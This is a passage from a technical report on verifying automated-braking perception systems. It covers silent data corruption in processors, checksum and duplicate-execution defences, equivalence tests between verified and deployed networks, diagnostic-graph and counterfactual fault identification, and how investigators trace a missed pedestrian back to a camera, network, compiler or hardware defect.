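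At the software level, *RAPID-DNN* (Debnath, Guha and colleagues, 2026) uses fault injection to decide which of two accelerator chips should run each layer of a network. The test covered five image classifiers, 512 images and simulated profiles of the chips. When one bit was flipped in each of a random tenth of the values, reassigning the layers raised average accuracy from 47.5 to 57.3 per cent and made the networks 2.4 per cent slower. Corrupting a tenth of the values is a stress test, far above any plausible rate of random flips. With 1 per cent of the values corrupted, accuracy rose by 0.5 to 1.3 percentage points. It's unclear why moving a layer helps, since the published procedure flips bits in the same way on both chips.

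Corrupting 1 per cent of the values in the second layer of AlexNet, an early image classifier, reduced accuracy by an average of 58 percentage points, so protecting a few layers may remove much of the risk. Flips in the lowest four of 16 bits had no measurable effect, even with a tenth of the values corrupted. That casts doubt on an earlier version of the method. *AFarePart* (Debnath, Guha and colleagues, 2025) flipped only those four bits, though at higher rates, and reported up to 27.7 per cent better fault tolerance.

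### Why permanent defects matter more

All these percentages apply only after a fault has struck. Suppose a bit flips in the braking car's array once in 10,000 hours. With one encounter every 50 hours and a critical moment of about a second, only one flip in 180,000 matters. If 0.55 per cent of those flips change the result, the rate is

10⁻⁴ × (1 / 180,000) × 0.0055 ≈ 3 × 10⁻¹² per hour,

far below the 10⁻⁷ in the fault tree. A permanent defect, by contrast, is present at every later encounter.

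Permanent defects usually do more than flip a single bit. In *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption*, Tung, Huang and colleagues (2026) used more than three million hours of simulator time to model a data-centre GPU down to its logic gates, holding individual signals at 0 or 1 to mimic such defects. About half of the 600 million corrupted values were zero, often because a control fault had stopped a calculation from running. Only 1.01 per cent were infinite or NaN. Among the remaining corrupted values, fewer than 40 per cent had a single flipped bit, and the exponent bits changed least often.

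An injection test that flips one random bit at a time therefore overrepresents large exponent errors and omits blocks of zeros. In the braking car, a block of zeros in an intermediate layer could erase the part of the image that contains the pedestrian without producing any suspicious values. Engineers should also inject blocks of zeros, and keep them in place over several frames so that the tracker cannot fill in the missing detections.

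### Defective processors in service

Most of the field evidence comes from data centres, because a large operator can compare thousands of identical chips. According to *Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* (2026), Meta found silent data corruption on about one machine in 1,000. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) cites Google's estimate of one event every week or two during Gemini training, and six interruptions in 54 days of training at Meta.

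ByteDance has since published more detailed records in *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), which reports 18 incidents on 13 faulty GPUs during 35 million monitored GPU-hours of language model training. Only three incidents caused a visible failure. Every incident came from a fault that recurred on the same GPU, which supports the emphasis on permanent defects. The faults were still hard to reproduce. On one faulty GPU, only one of 50 identical training runs went wrong.

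Zheng and colleagues examined 23 defective GPUs, also from ByteDance. Tests before deployment caught a quarter of the defects, while 40 per cent appeared about a year into service. Some GPUs gave wrong results only for particular operations or certain ranges of numbers. When the researchers reran the workloads that had exposed the defects, the share of runs with a wrong result ranged from one in 100 million to all of them.

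At ByteDance's rate of one faulty GPU per 2.7 million hours, a million cars driven 400 hours a year would accumulate 400 million hours, and about 150 of them would develop a defective processor every year. This estimate is only rough because data-centre GPUs work almost constantly at high load, car processors face vibration and cold starts, and ByteDance could count only the faults it detected.

Ma and colleagues measured the size of the errors by training identical models on healthy nodes (groups of chips) and on 15 nodes that had failed a cloud provider's tests. The healthy nodes' results matched bit for bit. The worst faulty node got 2.9 per cent of the values wrong in one type of calculation, while three faulty nodes made no errors in that experiment. Some wrong values were more than 100 times too large, but the error in the gradient, which determines each training update, never exceeded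 about 5 per cent of the gradient's size. The models' losses stayed similar while their weights drifted apart, although some later fine-tuning runs on faulty nodes had sudden spikes in loss.

Corruption during training is less serious for a safety case than corruption on the test computer or in the car. Training corruption may change the network's weights, but engineers then test the network with those weights. If the corruption happens on the test computer or in the car, the test results come from a computation that the car does not perform.

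### What the defences catch

| Defence | Measured result | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Error-correcting memory | Missed one single-bit flip that Lei and colleagues traced; error counts did not track corruption in the GPUs of Zheng and colleagues | Extra memory bits |
| Check for infinities and NaN | Would flag 1.01 per cent of the corrupted values of Tung and colleagues | Very low |
| Duplicate execution | No share measured in these studies | Twice the computation, or three times to correct errors as well |
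| Checksums and comparison of repeated work | Found 8 of 8 known faulty machines, given ten training runs each | 0.86 to 2.6 per cent more time |
| Maker's self-test | Found 2 of the same 8 machines | Hours per GPU |
| Synthetic stress tests | Found fewer than 40 per cent of defective GPUs at ByteDance | Depends on the test |

Error-correcting memory stores extra bits with each word so that it can repair a single flipped bit. It protects stored weights well, but it cannot detect when the processor calculated a wrong number before storing it.

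A range check raises an alarm or limits the value when a number is implausibly large. The 1.01 per cent in the table refers to values, and one defect can corrupt thousands of them, so a check might catch a larger share of defects. *Connecting the Impact of Silent Data Corruption With Different Training Characteristics*, an Amazon study, found that a suitable limit reduced the harm to training but did not prevent NaNs, and could make training worse on healthy hardware. An upper limit would not catch the zeros that dominated Tung and colleagues' results.

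Running the network twice and comparing the answers is more thorough, provided the second run uses different circuits. On the same circuits, a permanent defect could produce the same wrong answer both times. Even on different circuits, the comparison cannot reveal a compiler mistake, because both runs execute the same wrong program.

Checksums give some of the benefit with much less computation. To check a matrix product C = AB, the processor adds up each row of C and compares the sums with A multiplied by the row sums of B. For matrices of 1,000 by 1,000, the product takes a billion multiplications and additions, and the check takes about three million. Rounding makes the two results differ slightly even on a fault-free chip, so the check needs a tolerance. Lei and colleagues found that errors had to be about 10,000 times larger to be reliably detected with 16-bit sums than with 32-bit sums.

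Not all of their checks would work in a car. Comparisons of work that training repeats anyway detected 12 of the 18 incidents, but a car computes each frame only once. The car can still recompute a frame when a quick check indicates a possible error. Altenbernd and Wiesner (2026), in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, detect harmful updates and repeat only the latest training step. Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *TrainSDC*, routinely recompute one vulnerable part of the model and monitor others, which adds 1.65 to 6.76 per cent to the running time. The equivalent for the braking car would be to rerun one frame, which would take 30 milliseconds.

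A periodic self-test gives a processor fixed problems and checks its answers against known results. Meta (2025) tests its whole fleet this way every 45 to 60 days. The maker's test in the table did badly partly because all eight machines had already passed strict tests before they entered service. Lei and colleagues cite a recall of about 70 per cent from elsewhere, but a car's processor has also passed factory tests, so its remaining defects may be equally hard to find. One GPU with a memory fault passed every test immediately after a restart, then corrupted data again a month later. A car that tests its processor only at start-up would run the test when such a fault is least likely to show.

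If the car's self-check missed 75 per cent of corrupted computations, as the maker's test does, rather than 10 per cent, the processor's contribution to the fault tree would rise from 1 × 10⁻⁸ to 7.5 × 10⁻⁸ per hour. This would add only about 1 per cent to the car's total, but it would also mean 0.375 unreported corruptions per 100,000 encounters, nearly four times what the computation claim allows. The carmaker would need checksums or duplicate execution to keep that claim.

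### Checking that the deployed network matches the verified one

Engineers must first identify which version of the network they have verified. If they tested a 32-bit version and the car runs an 8-bit one, they tested a different function from the one in the car. They could try to limit the difference between the two, but it's cleaner to run the safety tests on the 8-bit version. Integer sums are also the same in any order unless they overflow, so most of the later comparison can be exact.

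The equivalence test needs a fixed set of frames, recorded at the network's input so that the camera and image processing cannot affect the result. The set should include many pedestrians with scores near 0.5. It should also cover a wide range of brightness and contrast, because some defects appear only with certain numerical values. The reference implementation is a plain, unoptimised program that computes the verified network. Engineers then make three comparisons.

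| Comparison | Required agreement | Likely cause of a mismatch |
|---|---|---|
| The reference program on two computers | Bit for bit | A faulty computer, or sums added in varying order |
| The compiled network in the car against the reference program | Scores within 0.01, box edges within 1 pixel | Compiler, number format or software library |
| The same compiled network on two of the car's processors | Bit for bit | A defective processor |

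The third comparison needs exact agreement because a tolerance can hide a defect. One of Zheng and colleagues' faulty GPUs produced errors smaller than 0.001, which could pass a limit of 0.01. Exact agreement requires the software to add numbers in a fixed order and to stop choosing between alternative routines at run time. In ByteDance's training system, these restrictions changed the time per step by less than 0.01 per cent. The test must also use the car's own settings. In Zheng and colleagues' tests, running the same training job on a different number of GPUs changed the loss more than a faulty GPU did.

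Engineers should apply the tolerance to every box rather than to the average, because a small average difference can include large errors. If the scores of 50 boxes out of 100,000 fell from 1 to 0 and the rest stayed the same, the average difference would be only 0.0005. *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (2026) reports that Meta's models trained on two makers' chips agreed to within 0.3 per cent in loss. This helps to show that training works on both chips, but loss is also an average, so the figure is weak evidence about individual outputs.

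The frames need no labels, so a large test takes little effort. To show with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than one frame in a million deviates, engineers need about three million frames without a deviation, or 28 hours of video at 30 frames a second. Neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so the video should come from many short drives. During the test, engineers also record the longest computation time with the processor at its highest permitted temperature, because an occasional late frame would barely change the average.

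Engineers repeat the test after every change of compiler, driver, library, number format or chip version, even if the weights are unchanged. A compiler bug contributed to the faults that degraded Anthropic's Claude models in 2025. When a comparison fails, engineers can check the outputs layer by layer to find where the two versions first diverge. In Zheng and colleagues' training system, checking each layer added 37 per cent to the running time, and checking every small GPU program added 684 per cent. Heavy checking also made two of the faulty GPUs err less often, so it can hide a defect.

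## Identifying the faulty component while the system runs

The equivalence test needs a reference computer and hours of stored video, so engineers run it in a laboratory. The braking car must check itself on the road, using only what it can measure in a fraction of a second. Detection means finding that something is wrong, and identification means finding which component is responsible.

Detecting an error is often enough to protect a pedestrian, because the car can slow down whatever the cause. Identifying the faulty component matters because different causes need different repairs. In *Monitoring of Perception Systems*, Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone add that designers can use identified faults to decide which components need more work, and regulators can use them to trace the steps that led to an accident.

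### Failure modes, tests and the diagnostic graph

Antonante and colleagues describe a perception system as a set of modules and their outputs. Each module and output has failure modes, which are active or inactive at any moment. For example, a camera-based detector might have the failure mode "image unlike the training data", and its output, a list of obstacles, might have the failure mode "missed obstacle". In this report's terms, an output's failure mode is an error, and a module's failure mode is the fault or functional insufficiency that causes it.

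Modules and outputs need separate entries because a car can check whether an output is plausible but can rarely measure whether a module is working properly. While driving, the car mainly has to identify unreliable outputs, but the engineers who repair it need to know which module is faulty.

The variable fᵢ is 1 when failure mode i is active and 0 otherwise. Detection means finding out whether any fᵢ is 1, and identification means finding out which ones are. The list of failure modes comes from a design analysis such as FMEA or a fault tree. Engineers can add an "unknown" failure mode to each module and output for problems they did not foresee.

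A diagnostic test is a check that passes or fails, and its scope is the set of failure modes it covers. For example, the scope of a test that compares the obstacles reported by a camera and a lidar includes errors in both. If the two lists differ, either at least one is wrong or the test has raised a false alarm, but engineers cannot tell which from this test alone. They therefore combine several tests and call the full set of results a syndrome.

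The diagnostic graph has a node for each failure mode and each test, and a line from each test to every failure mode in its scope. It also includes relations known from the design, such as the rule that a module that produces a wrong output has an active failure mode. Existing monitors become tests in the graph. An out-of-distribution monitor, for example, becomes a test with a single failure mode in its scope.

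Experts draw the graph by hand and can make mistakes. An unnecessary line usually does little harm when the monitor learns its probabilities from data, because training can reduce the line's influence to nothing. Training cannot add a missing line, so Antonante and colleagues suggest including lines the experts are unsure about.

### From test results to a cause

The simplest models of a test specify which results are possible for each combination of active failure modes.

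| Model | No failure mode in scope active | Some active | All active |
|---|---|---|---|
| OR | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Weak-OR | Pass | Fail | Pass or fail |
| Weaker-OR | Pass | Pass or fail | Pass or fail |

An OR test is ideal but hard to build. Two classifiers trained on similar data may both mistake a pedestrian for a post, in which case a comparison finds no difference. The Weak-OR model allows for such agreement. The Weaker-OR model guarantees only that a test passes when nothing in its scope is wrong. (The 2022 preprint prints "pass" and "fail" the wrong way round in its Weak-OR formula, which the journal version of 2023 corrects.)

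With these models, the monitor searches for the smallest set of active failure modes consistent with every test result and every design relation, by minimising f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ subject to those constraints. Preferring few faults makes sense when faults are rare and independent, but it can mislead when one cause affects several parts, as the hot enclosure did in the fault tree.

None of the three models allows for false alarms. The Noisy-OR model does, by giving each failure mode in a test's scope a detection probability dᵢ and a false alarm probability aᵢ:

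P(pass | f) = ∏ (1 − dᵢ)^fᵢ × (1 − aᵢ)^(1 − fᵢ).

The symbol ∏ multiplies the terms for all failure modes in the scope. The test misses an active failure mode with probability 1 − dᵢ and avoids a false alarm on an inactive one with probability 1 − aᵢ. It passes only if it misses every active failure mode and raises no false alarm on any inactive one.

The monitor then uses Bayes' rule to infer the faults from the test results. It multiplies the prior probability of each combination of faults by the probability of each observed test result given that combination, and scales the products so that they add up to 1. With 16 failure modes there are 65,536 combinations, so Antonante and colleagues use an approximate method on a factor graph, which is the diagnostic graph with a numerical weight for each possible setting of a relation.

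### Three channels compared in pairs

Suppose the braking car also had a lidar and a radar, which locates objects by their radio reflections. A channel here means a sensor and everything between it and its list of obstacles. Assume, for illustration, that each channel is faulty in any frame with probability 0.01, and that each comparison has a detection probability of 0.9 and a false alarm probability of 0.02 for each of its two channels.

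If both channels are healthy, a comparison between them passes with probability 0.98 × 0.98 = 0.9604 and fails with probability 0.0396. If exactly one is faulty, it passes with probability 0.1 × 0.98 = 0.098 and fails with probability 0.902. Suppose the camera disagrees with both the lidar and the radar, which agree with each other.

| Faulty channels | Prior probability | Probability of these results | Product | Final probability |
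|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera only | 0.0098 | 0.902² × 0.9604 = 0.781 | 0.00766 | 83.2% |
| None | 0.9703 | 0.0396² × 0.9604 = 0.0015 | 0.00146 | 15.9% |
| Lidar only or radar only | 0.0196 | 0.902 × 0.0396 × 0.098 = 0.0035 | 0.00007 | 0.7% |
| Two or three channels | 0.0003 | 0.061 on average | 0.00002 | 0.2% |

The camera channel is faulty with probability 0.83, counting the rare cases in which another channel is faulty too. Two false alarms rarely coincide, but "none" still has a probability of 16 per cent because healthy frames are far more common than faulty ones. In 100,000 frames, about 97,000 have no fault, and 146 of those produce this pattern by chance. Only 980 have a fault in the camera channel alone, and 766 of those produce it.

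If the same pattern appears in the next frame, the probability that nothing is wrong falls below 0.1 per cent, assuming that a fault would last for both frames and that false alarms are independent. But false alarms may not be independent. For example, a pedestrian just outside the camera's view may still be visible to the lidar and the radar. If the monitor slightly misplaces the edge of the camera's view, both camera comparisons fail together and keep failing while the pedestrian stands there. If this happens in 1 per cent of frames, then after a single occurrence of the pattern, the probability of a faulty camera channel is only 0.41, and the probability of no fault is 0.58.

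The result is also sensitive to the prior. Real driving contains few faults, so Antonante and colleagues recommend training the monitor on a fairly balanced dataset, and 51 per cent of their training samples contained a failure. In the three-channel example, about half of all frames would contain a fault if each channel had a 0.2 probability of being faulty. The same test results would then give a 0.98 probability that the camera channel is faulty and a 0.007 probability that there is no fault. A monitor that learned its prior from such data would be overconfident on the road unless engineers corrected it. Antonante and colleagues warn that discarding fault-free samples to balance a dataset can bias the probabilities.

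### Separating the camera from its network

The 0.83 figure covers the whole camera channel. A fogged lens and a gap in the network's training can produce the same list of obstacles, so comparisons with lidar and radar cannot distinguish between them. More comparisons can increase confidence that the channel is faulty, but they don't change the relative probabilities of the two causes.

A test of the raw image can distinguish a camera fault from a network fault because the network does not affect that image. Suppose the camera and its network were equally likely to be faulty before the test, and a check of blur and exposure detects a camera fault with probability 0.9 and raises a false alarm with probability 0.02. The table shows how the result of this check changes the probabilities of each fault. The small remaining probability is for faults in the other channels.

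| Raw-image check | Camera faulty | Network at fault | Nothing faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not yet run | 42% | 42% | 16% |
| Fails | 97% | 2% | 1% |
| Passes | 7% | 67% | 25% |

If the camera fails the check, it is almost certainly faulty. A pass is weaker evidence that the network is at fault, because the comparisons may have raised false alarms and the check misses a tenth of camera faults.

This calculation treats everything after the raw image as the network. To tell network faults from faults in the image processing or the processor, the car needs a test at each boundary. The car in the running example has only a camera, so it cannot compare sensors, but it can run tests like these. The table applies them to the five causes of a missed pedestrian from the start of the report, assuming each test works perfectly.

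| Cause | Blur and exposure of the raw frame | Pixel range at the network's input | Checksums of weights and arithmetic | Age of the frame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Condensation on the lens | Fail | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Wrong brightness scale | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Too few half-hidden people in training | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Flipped bit in a weight | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
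| Overheated processor | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail |

Each non-model fault produces its own pattern of results across the four tests. When the network is at fault, all four tests pass, just as they do when the car is working perfectly. The car can therefore attribute an error to the network only by elimination, after other evidence has shown that an error exists.

Tests that span several frames provide some of that evidence. For example, they can check that a pedestrian doesn't vanish from the middle of the road. Antonante and colleagues quote a rule from earlier work that an object classified as a cyclist with a probability above 0.7 must still be classified as one, with a probability above 0.6, for the next five frames. But these tests miss a pedestrian whom the network never detects, because there is no earlier detection to compare against. A second sensor can help catch this error. If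 a lidar detects an obstacle where the camera channel detects none, the mismatch shows that something is wrong, and the other tests can then narrow down the cause.

### How many faults the tests can tell apart

A system's diagnosability is the largest number κ for which the test results always identify the active failure modes correctly when no more than κ are active. Preparata, Metze and Chien introduced the concept in 1967 for groups of computer processors that test one another. *Monitoring and Diagnosability of Perception Systems* (2020), a forerunner of the diagnostic-graph paper, applied it to perception.

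If each of the three channels counts as one failure mode and the comparisons are Weak-OR tests, κ is 1. Suppose the camera and the lidar agree, but both disagree with the radar. Either the radar is wrong, or the camera and the lidar are wrong in the same way. The explanation with the fewest faults is a faulty radar. But a pedestrian in a dark coat reflects little light, so the camera and the lidar may both miss them while the radar detects them. The monitor would then identify the only working channel as the faulty one. If the car responded by ignoring the radar, it would drive on towards the pedestrian.

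The Noisy-OR model makes the same mistake in this example, assigning the radar a probability of 0.83. It assumes that each faulty channel has an independent chance of triggering the comparison. Two faulty channels therefore agree only 1 per cent of the time in the model, which is far too low for sensors with a shared blind spot.

For Weak-OR tests that each cover two failure modes, κ, the number of simultaneous faults the tests are guaranteed to identify, is at most (N − 1)/2, where N is the number of failure modes. With four channels, if two are wrong in the same way, the results could look the same as if the other two were wrong. With five channels, comparing every pair can guarantee that two faults are identified. With Weaker-OR tests, κ is zero because a fault might pass every test.

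Adding sensors that share weaknesses therefore helps less than the formula suggests. By the formula, a car with five identical cameras and five copies of one network has a κ of 2. But a gap in the network's training can make all five channels miss the same pedestrian, and then every comparison passes. The guarantee doesn't cover this case because it holds only when at most two channels are faulty. Sensors that work on different physical principles are less likely to fail together, though they sometimes do, as the dark coat example shows.

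### Experiments with the Apollo driving system

Antonante and colleagues tested diagnostic graphs in a driving simulator on version 7 of Apollo, the Baidu system described earlier. The simulated car detected obstacles with a lidar, a radar and a front camera. The ten scenarios included a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked truck, an overturned truck, a cyclist at a junction, cars cutting in and two turkeys on the road. They also varied the time of day and added rain and fog.

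The graph's four channels were camera, lidar, radar and the software that fuses their results. Three tests compared each pair of channels, making 18 tests in all. One test failed if the two channels reported different numbers of obstacles in the area both covered, another if matched obstacles were at least 2.5 metres apart, and the last if the channels classified a matched obstacle differently. The monitor ran these tests every 0.3 seconds.

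Two baselines used simple rules. When a test failed, one rule marked everything in the test's scope as faulty. The other marked only the less trusted channel, ranking radar most reliable, followed by fusion, lidar and camera. The researchers also trained several graph neural networks, which learn to predict the active failure modes directly from the graph and the test results. The table shows the percentage of failure modes that each method correctly classified as active or inactive.

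| Method | Outputs | Modules | All | Time (milliseconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factor graph | 96.7 | 83.0 | 93.3 | 0.79 |
| Best graph neural network | 96.5 | 82.0 | 92.8 | 0.59 |
| Least trusted channel | 94.7 | 85.6 | 92.4 | 0.10 |
| Smallest set of faults | 93.7 | 83.2 | 91.1 | 3.25 |
| Everything in scope | 89.1 | 72.1 | 84.9 | 0.10 |

The factor graph was best at identifying wrong outputs, but the fixed ranking was better at identifying faulty modules, which is what attribution requires. The tests compare outputs, so the monitor has to infer the state of each module from them. The ranking may also have done well partly because of these particular scenarios, since it will be wrong whenever the radar is the faulty channel.

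High accuracy is easy to achieve when most failure modes are inactive. In the scenario with the hidden pedestrian, a monitor that always reported healthy modules would have been about 88 per cent accurate. A version of the factor graph that combined two successive sets of tests classified 88.7 per cent of module states correctly but found only 20 per cent of the faulty modules, while the smallest-set method found 75 per cent.

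The methods rank differently on detection, which is judging whether there is a fault at all. The smallest-set method and both baselines raise an alarm as soon as any test fails, and they were correct in 89.1 per cent of samples. The factor graph was correct in 76.7 per cent because it sometimes classifies a failed test as a false alarm. A car could sensibly slow down when any test fails and then run the factor graph to look for the cause.

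Antonante and colleagues calculated a diagnosability of 5 for this graph with OR tests, 3 with Weak-OR tests and 0 with Weaker-OR tests. These are numbers of failure modes, and a missed obstacle activates two, one for the module and one for its output. A diagnosability of 3 therefore covers one channel that misses an obstacle, but not two. The smallest-set method in the experiments assumed Weaker-OR tests, so its results had no guarantee. The fused output is also an unreliable check on the other three channels, because it depends on them and can repeat their mistakes.

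For tests that sometimes err, the paper gives a statistical limit instead. With probability at least 1 − δ,

expected mistakes ≤ average mistakes observed + N × √(ln(2/δ) / 2n),

where N is the number of failure modes and n the number of samples. The factor graph misclassified about 1.1 of the 16 failure modes per sample. With 165 test samples and 95 per cent confidence, the second term adds 1.7, so the limit is about 2.8 mistakes per sample. That is a loose guarantee, and it requires independent samples. The researchers split their data at random, so a test sample could come from 0.3 seconds before or after a training sample, when the scene was almost the same.

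A separate scenario tested the factor graph on something new, a deer crossing the road. The radar detected the deer and the camera did not, so the comparison failed and the monitor identified the camera's missed detection 7.19 seconds before the collision. The car needed 1.4 seconds to stop. Shortly after the first alarm, the deer left the radar's view and entered the lidar's. The camera and the lidar both missed it, so no test failed and the alarm stopped until the radar detected the deer again. In ten runs with different light and weather, the alarm came an average of 7.54 seconds before the collision, with no false alarms.

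The monitor in these experiments did not control the car, and it treated every fault alike. *Task-Aware Risk Estimation of Perception Failures for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) adds an estimate of the danger. When a monitor reports a perception failure, the method constructs a plausible alternative scene and compares the risk of the car's planned path in the two scenes. A large error far from the path may need no response, while a small error about a pedestrian ahead may require braking. On the NuPlan driving dataset, the method doubled the best baseline's F1 score, which accounts for both false alarms and missed dangers.

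*Goal-oriented Communication for Fast and Robust Robotic Fault Detection and Recovery* (2026) similarly limits detection to what matters for a robot's task. Its monitor checks whether the spatial relationships between the robot, the target object and the target container change as expected, so false detections elsewhere in the scene have no effect. An update takes about 150 milliseconds, and the next one usually catches a fault that the monitor missed. The braking car travels about 2 metres during one update at 50 km/h, and the next update may also miss the fault if the cause of the first miss persists. The monitor detects that the task has gone wrong but does not identify the faulty component.

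### Choosing actions that make faults easier to tell apart

A system with only one camera can get more information about a fault by changing what it does. *A Counterfactual Reasoning Framework for Fault Diagnosis in Robot Perception Systems* (Han, Taheri and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that needs no duplicate sensors. It predicts the results the system's tests would give under each possible fault if the robot moved in a certain way, and compares them with the actual results.

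Suppose the braking car's image contains a dark patch straight ahead, which could be a smear on the lens or a real object. If the car drives straight on, either one stays in nearly the same place. If the car turns by one degree, a real object shifts by about 17 pixels, given the camera's focal length of 1,000 pixels, while a smear doesn't move. The table gives illustrative probabilities that the patch appears to stay put, and the probability that it is a smear if it does, starting from even odds.

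| Action | If it is a smear | If it is an object | Probability of a smear after the patch stays put |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive straight on | 0.98 | 0.90 | 52% |
| Turn by one degree | 0.98 | 0.05 | 95% |

Han and colleagues measure the value of an action by how far apart it makes the predicted test results. They use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, D(p, q) = Σ p ln(p/q), which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they differ. In the example, it is 0.05 for driving straight and 2.8 for turning. The full method adds up the divergences between each fault and both the healthy state and every other fault. It gives the most weight to the faults that currently seem most likely, and subtracts a penalty if the action takes the robot too far from its planned path. A search algorithm tries sequences of actions in simulation and selects the best.

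After each action, the method updates the weight wᵢ of each fault i in proportion to how well that fault predicted the new result r:

new wᵢ = wᵢ × P(r | action, fault i) / Σⱼ wⱼ × P(r | action, fault j).

The predictions are "counterfactual" because the method sets the fault by assumption instead of looking up past cases of it. This avoids the kind of misleading correlation that Gansch and colleagues found between bright light and detection.

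Han and colleagues tested the method in a simulation of a spacecraft that navigates around the asteroid Apophis with a single camera. They considered three possible problems: unwanted rotation that made the scene move too quickly, a broken lens that produced random pixels, and lighting so extreme that parts of the surface were invisible. They used six measurements as tests, including the number of recognisable surface points, the number that stayed in the same place in the image, and the image's sharpness. A broken lens mainly increased the number of stationary points, while extreme lighting reduced the number of recognisable points and left the measurements of motion nearly normal.

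Every method in the comparison identified severe faults within 0.4 seconds, including one that used only fixed thresholds. With mild faults, only the version that chose its own actions succeeded in all three cases. The version that only observed failed to detect the unwanted rotation. Results from the fixed thresholds depended heavily on the scene, and random movements helped less than chosen ones.

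The results support acting to diagnose faults, at least those too mild to be obvious. The method can also separate a damaged camera from a scene that offers too little to see, which comparisons between sensors often can't do. However, none of the three hypotheses was an error by a neural network, so the experiment didn't test whether the method can tell a camera's fault from a network's. Han and colleagues also assume that only one fault is present at a time, which excludes combinations such as low sun and a network that is weak on low contrast. The weights always add up to 1 across the listed faults, so an unlisted fault would raise the weight of whichever listed one resembles it most. The researchers estimated each distribution of test results from only 30 simulated cases.

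The braking car can run its washer, which is a safer test than steering. If the dark patch disappears, it was on the glass. But this diagnosis is too slow to help when a pedestrian has just stepped out. Even the 0.4 seconds that was enough for severe faults on the spacecraft would exceed the car's reserve of 0.28 seconds. The car should brake or slow down as soon as it detects a problem, and look for the cause once the road is clear.

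## Finding the origin of a failure from records

After a failure, an investigator has weeks to work and can use a reference computer and other cars of the same model, but still depends on what the failed car recorded. Suppose a car that should brake automatically hits a pedestrian at 30 km/h without braking. The investigator can tell little about the cause from the collision alone, a problem that *A Systematic Mapping Study on the Debugging of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) lists among the biggest challenges in debugging such systems.

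### The procedure

1. Preserve the records. Before anyone restarts, updates or washes the car, the investigator copies the recordings, the software and the contents of the processor's memory, and photographs the lens. A restart would reload the weights and erase a flipped bit. Checksums of the copies, kept elsewhere, make later changes detectable.
2. Check the input. The investigator runs the automatic contract check on the recorded frames, then processes the raw frames with a reference copy of the image-processing software and compares the result with the pixels that reached the network. It is best to do this before looking at the network's output, which could otherwise influence the judgement of the images.
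3. Replay the network's recorded input through the reference network, the plain program that computes the verified function.
4. Replay the same input on the car's own processor with its own software, and then on an identical processor from another car.
5. Replace one component's output with a correct one and run the rest of the system. For example, a person draws the correct boxes on the recorded frames, and the tracker and brake controller process them.
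6. Assign the failure to one of the claims in the safety case, to an interaction or to "unknown", and note the type of cause.

The investigator can replace the boxes without a simulator here. Until the corrected system would have braked, the car moved as it did in the recording, so the recorded frames remain valid. The investigator only has to check whether the brake command now comes early enough. If the failure was an unnecessary swerve, the later frames would depend on the swerve, so a simulator would have to generate new ones.

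The table shows the conclusion that each pattern supports.

| Recorded input | Boxes the car recorded | Reference network | Car's processor / identical processor | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw frame breaks the contract, and the car did not report it | No pedestrian | Misses | Misses / misses | Sensor chain: the camera or its lens, and the check that should have reported the frame |
| Raw frame is good, but the processed pixels are wrong | No pedestrian | Misses | Misses / misses | Sensor chain: image-processing software |
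| Good frame, too old | Correct but late | Finds | Finds / finds | A delay, which the time stamps can locate |
| Meets the contract | No pedestrian | Misses | Misses / misses | Network |
| Meets the contract | No pedestrian | Finds | Misses / misses | Computation: compiler, number format or software library |
| Meets the contract | No pedestrian | Finds | Misses / finds | Computation: a defect in this car's processor |
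| Meets the contract | No pedestrian | Finds | Finds / finds | A transient fault if a hardware record supports it, otherwise unknown |
| Meets the contract | Correct and on time | Finds | Finds / finds | Tracker or brake controller |
| Missing | Any | Cannot run | Cannot run | Unknown |

Both processors must use the released weights for this comparison. If the investigator loads the preserved memory instead, any flipped bit in it is loaded onto both, and both miss the pedestrian, as they would with a compiler mistake. Comparing the preserved weights with the released ones reveals the flipped bit directly.

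A frame that breaks the contract doesn't rule out a fault in the network. If the lens was fogged and the pedestrian wore a dark coat against a dark wall, the network might have missed them even with a clean lens. To check, an investigator should look for sharp frames of the same pedestrian earlier in the recording, or drive the scene again with a clean lens.

### What the car has to record

| Record | What the investigator does with it |
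|---|---|
| Raw frames | Checks the camera and lens separately from the image processing |
| Pixels at the network's input | Replays the network exactly |
| Time stamps at exposure and at each later stage, with the offsets between clocks | Finds where a delay arose |
| Calibration in use at the time | Recalculates distances |
| Versions and checksums of software, settings and weights | Rebuilds the system as it was |
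| Boxes and scores before the filter, tracks and brake commands | Finds the earliest wrong value and replaces it |
| Hardware error counters, temperatures and results of self-checks | Looks for evidence of a fault that has since disappeared |

The images take up nearly all the space. If the camera's raw frames have 1,920 × 1,080 pixels at 12 bits each, one frame takes 3.1 megabytes, and 30 frames a second take 93 megabytes a second. The network's input adds 21 megabytes a second if it is 640 × 360 pixels in three colours at 8 bits each. Everything else in the table should fit into one more megabyte a second. At about 115 megabytes a second in total, a car driven 400 hours a year would produce 166 terabytes a year, so nobody will store all of it.

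A more realistic design keeps the latest 20 seconds in working memory and saves them, with the following 10 seconds, when something triggers the recorder. Each clip takes about 3.5 gigabytes. If the recorder triggers once in 100 hours, each car saves four clips a year, or 14 gigabytes, which it can easily hold. Uploading every clip from a million cars would take 14 petabytes of storage a year. CLEPA, the European suppliers' association, warns in *Automated driving moves closer to deployment as UN adopts global safety framework* (2026) that rules requiring excessive data retention could needlessly raise cloud storage costs. Keeping clips in the car and uploading only those under investigation would avoid most of that expense.

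Ordinary video compression would make the clips many times smaller, but it changes pixel values. A pedestrian who scored 0.497 in the car might score 0.505 in the replay, and the investigator would wrongly suspect the processor. Lossless compression avoids this problem.

The choice of trigger matters as much as the size of the clip. A missed pedestrian can't trigger a recording, because the car has no detection to react to. The trigger has to be another signal, such as hard braking by the driver or a light impact on the bumper.

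### Replacing one component at a time

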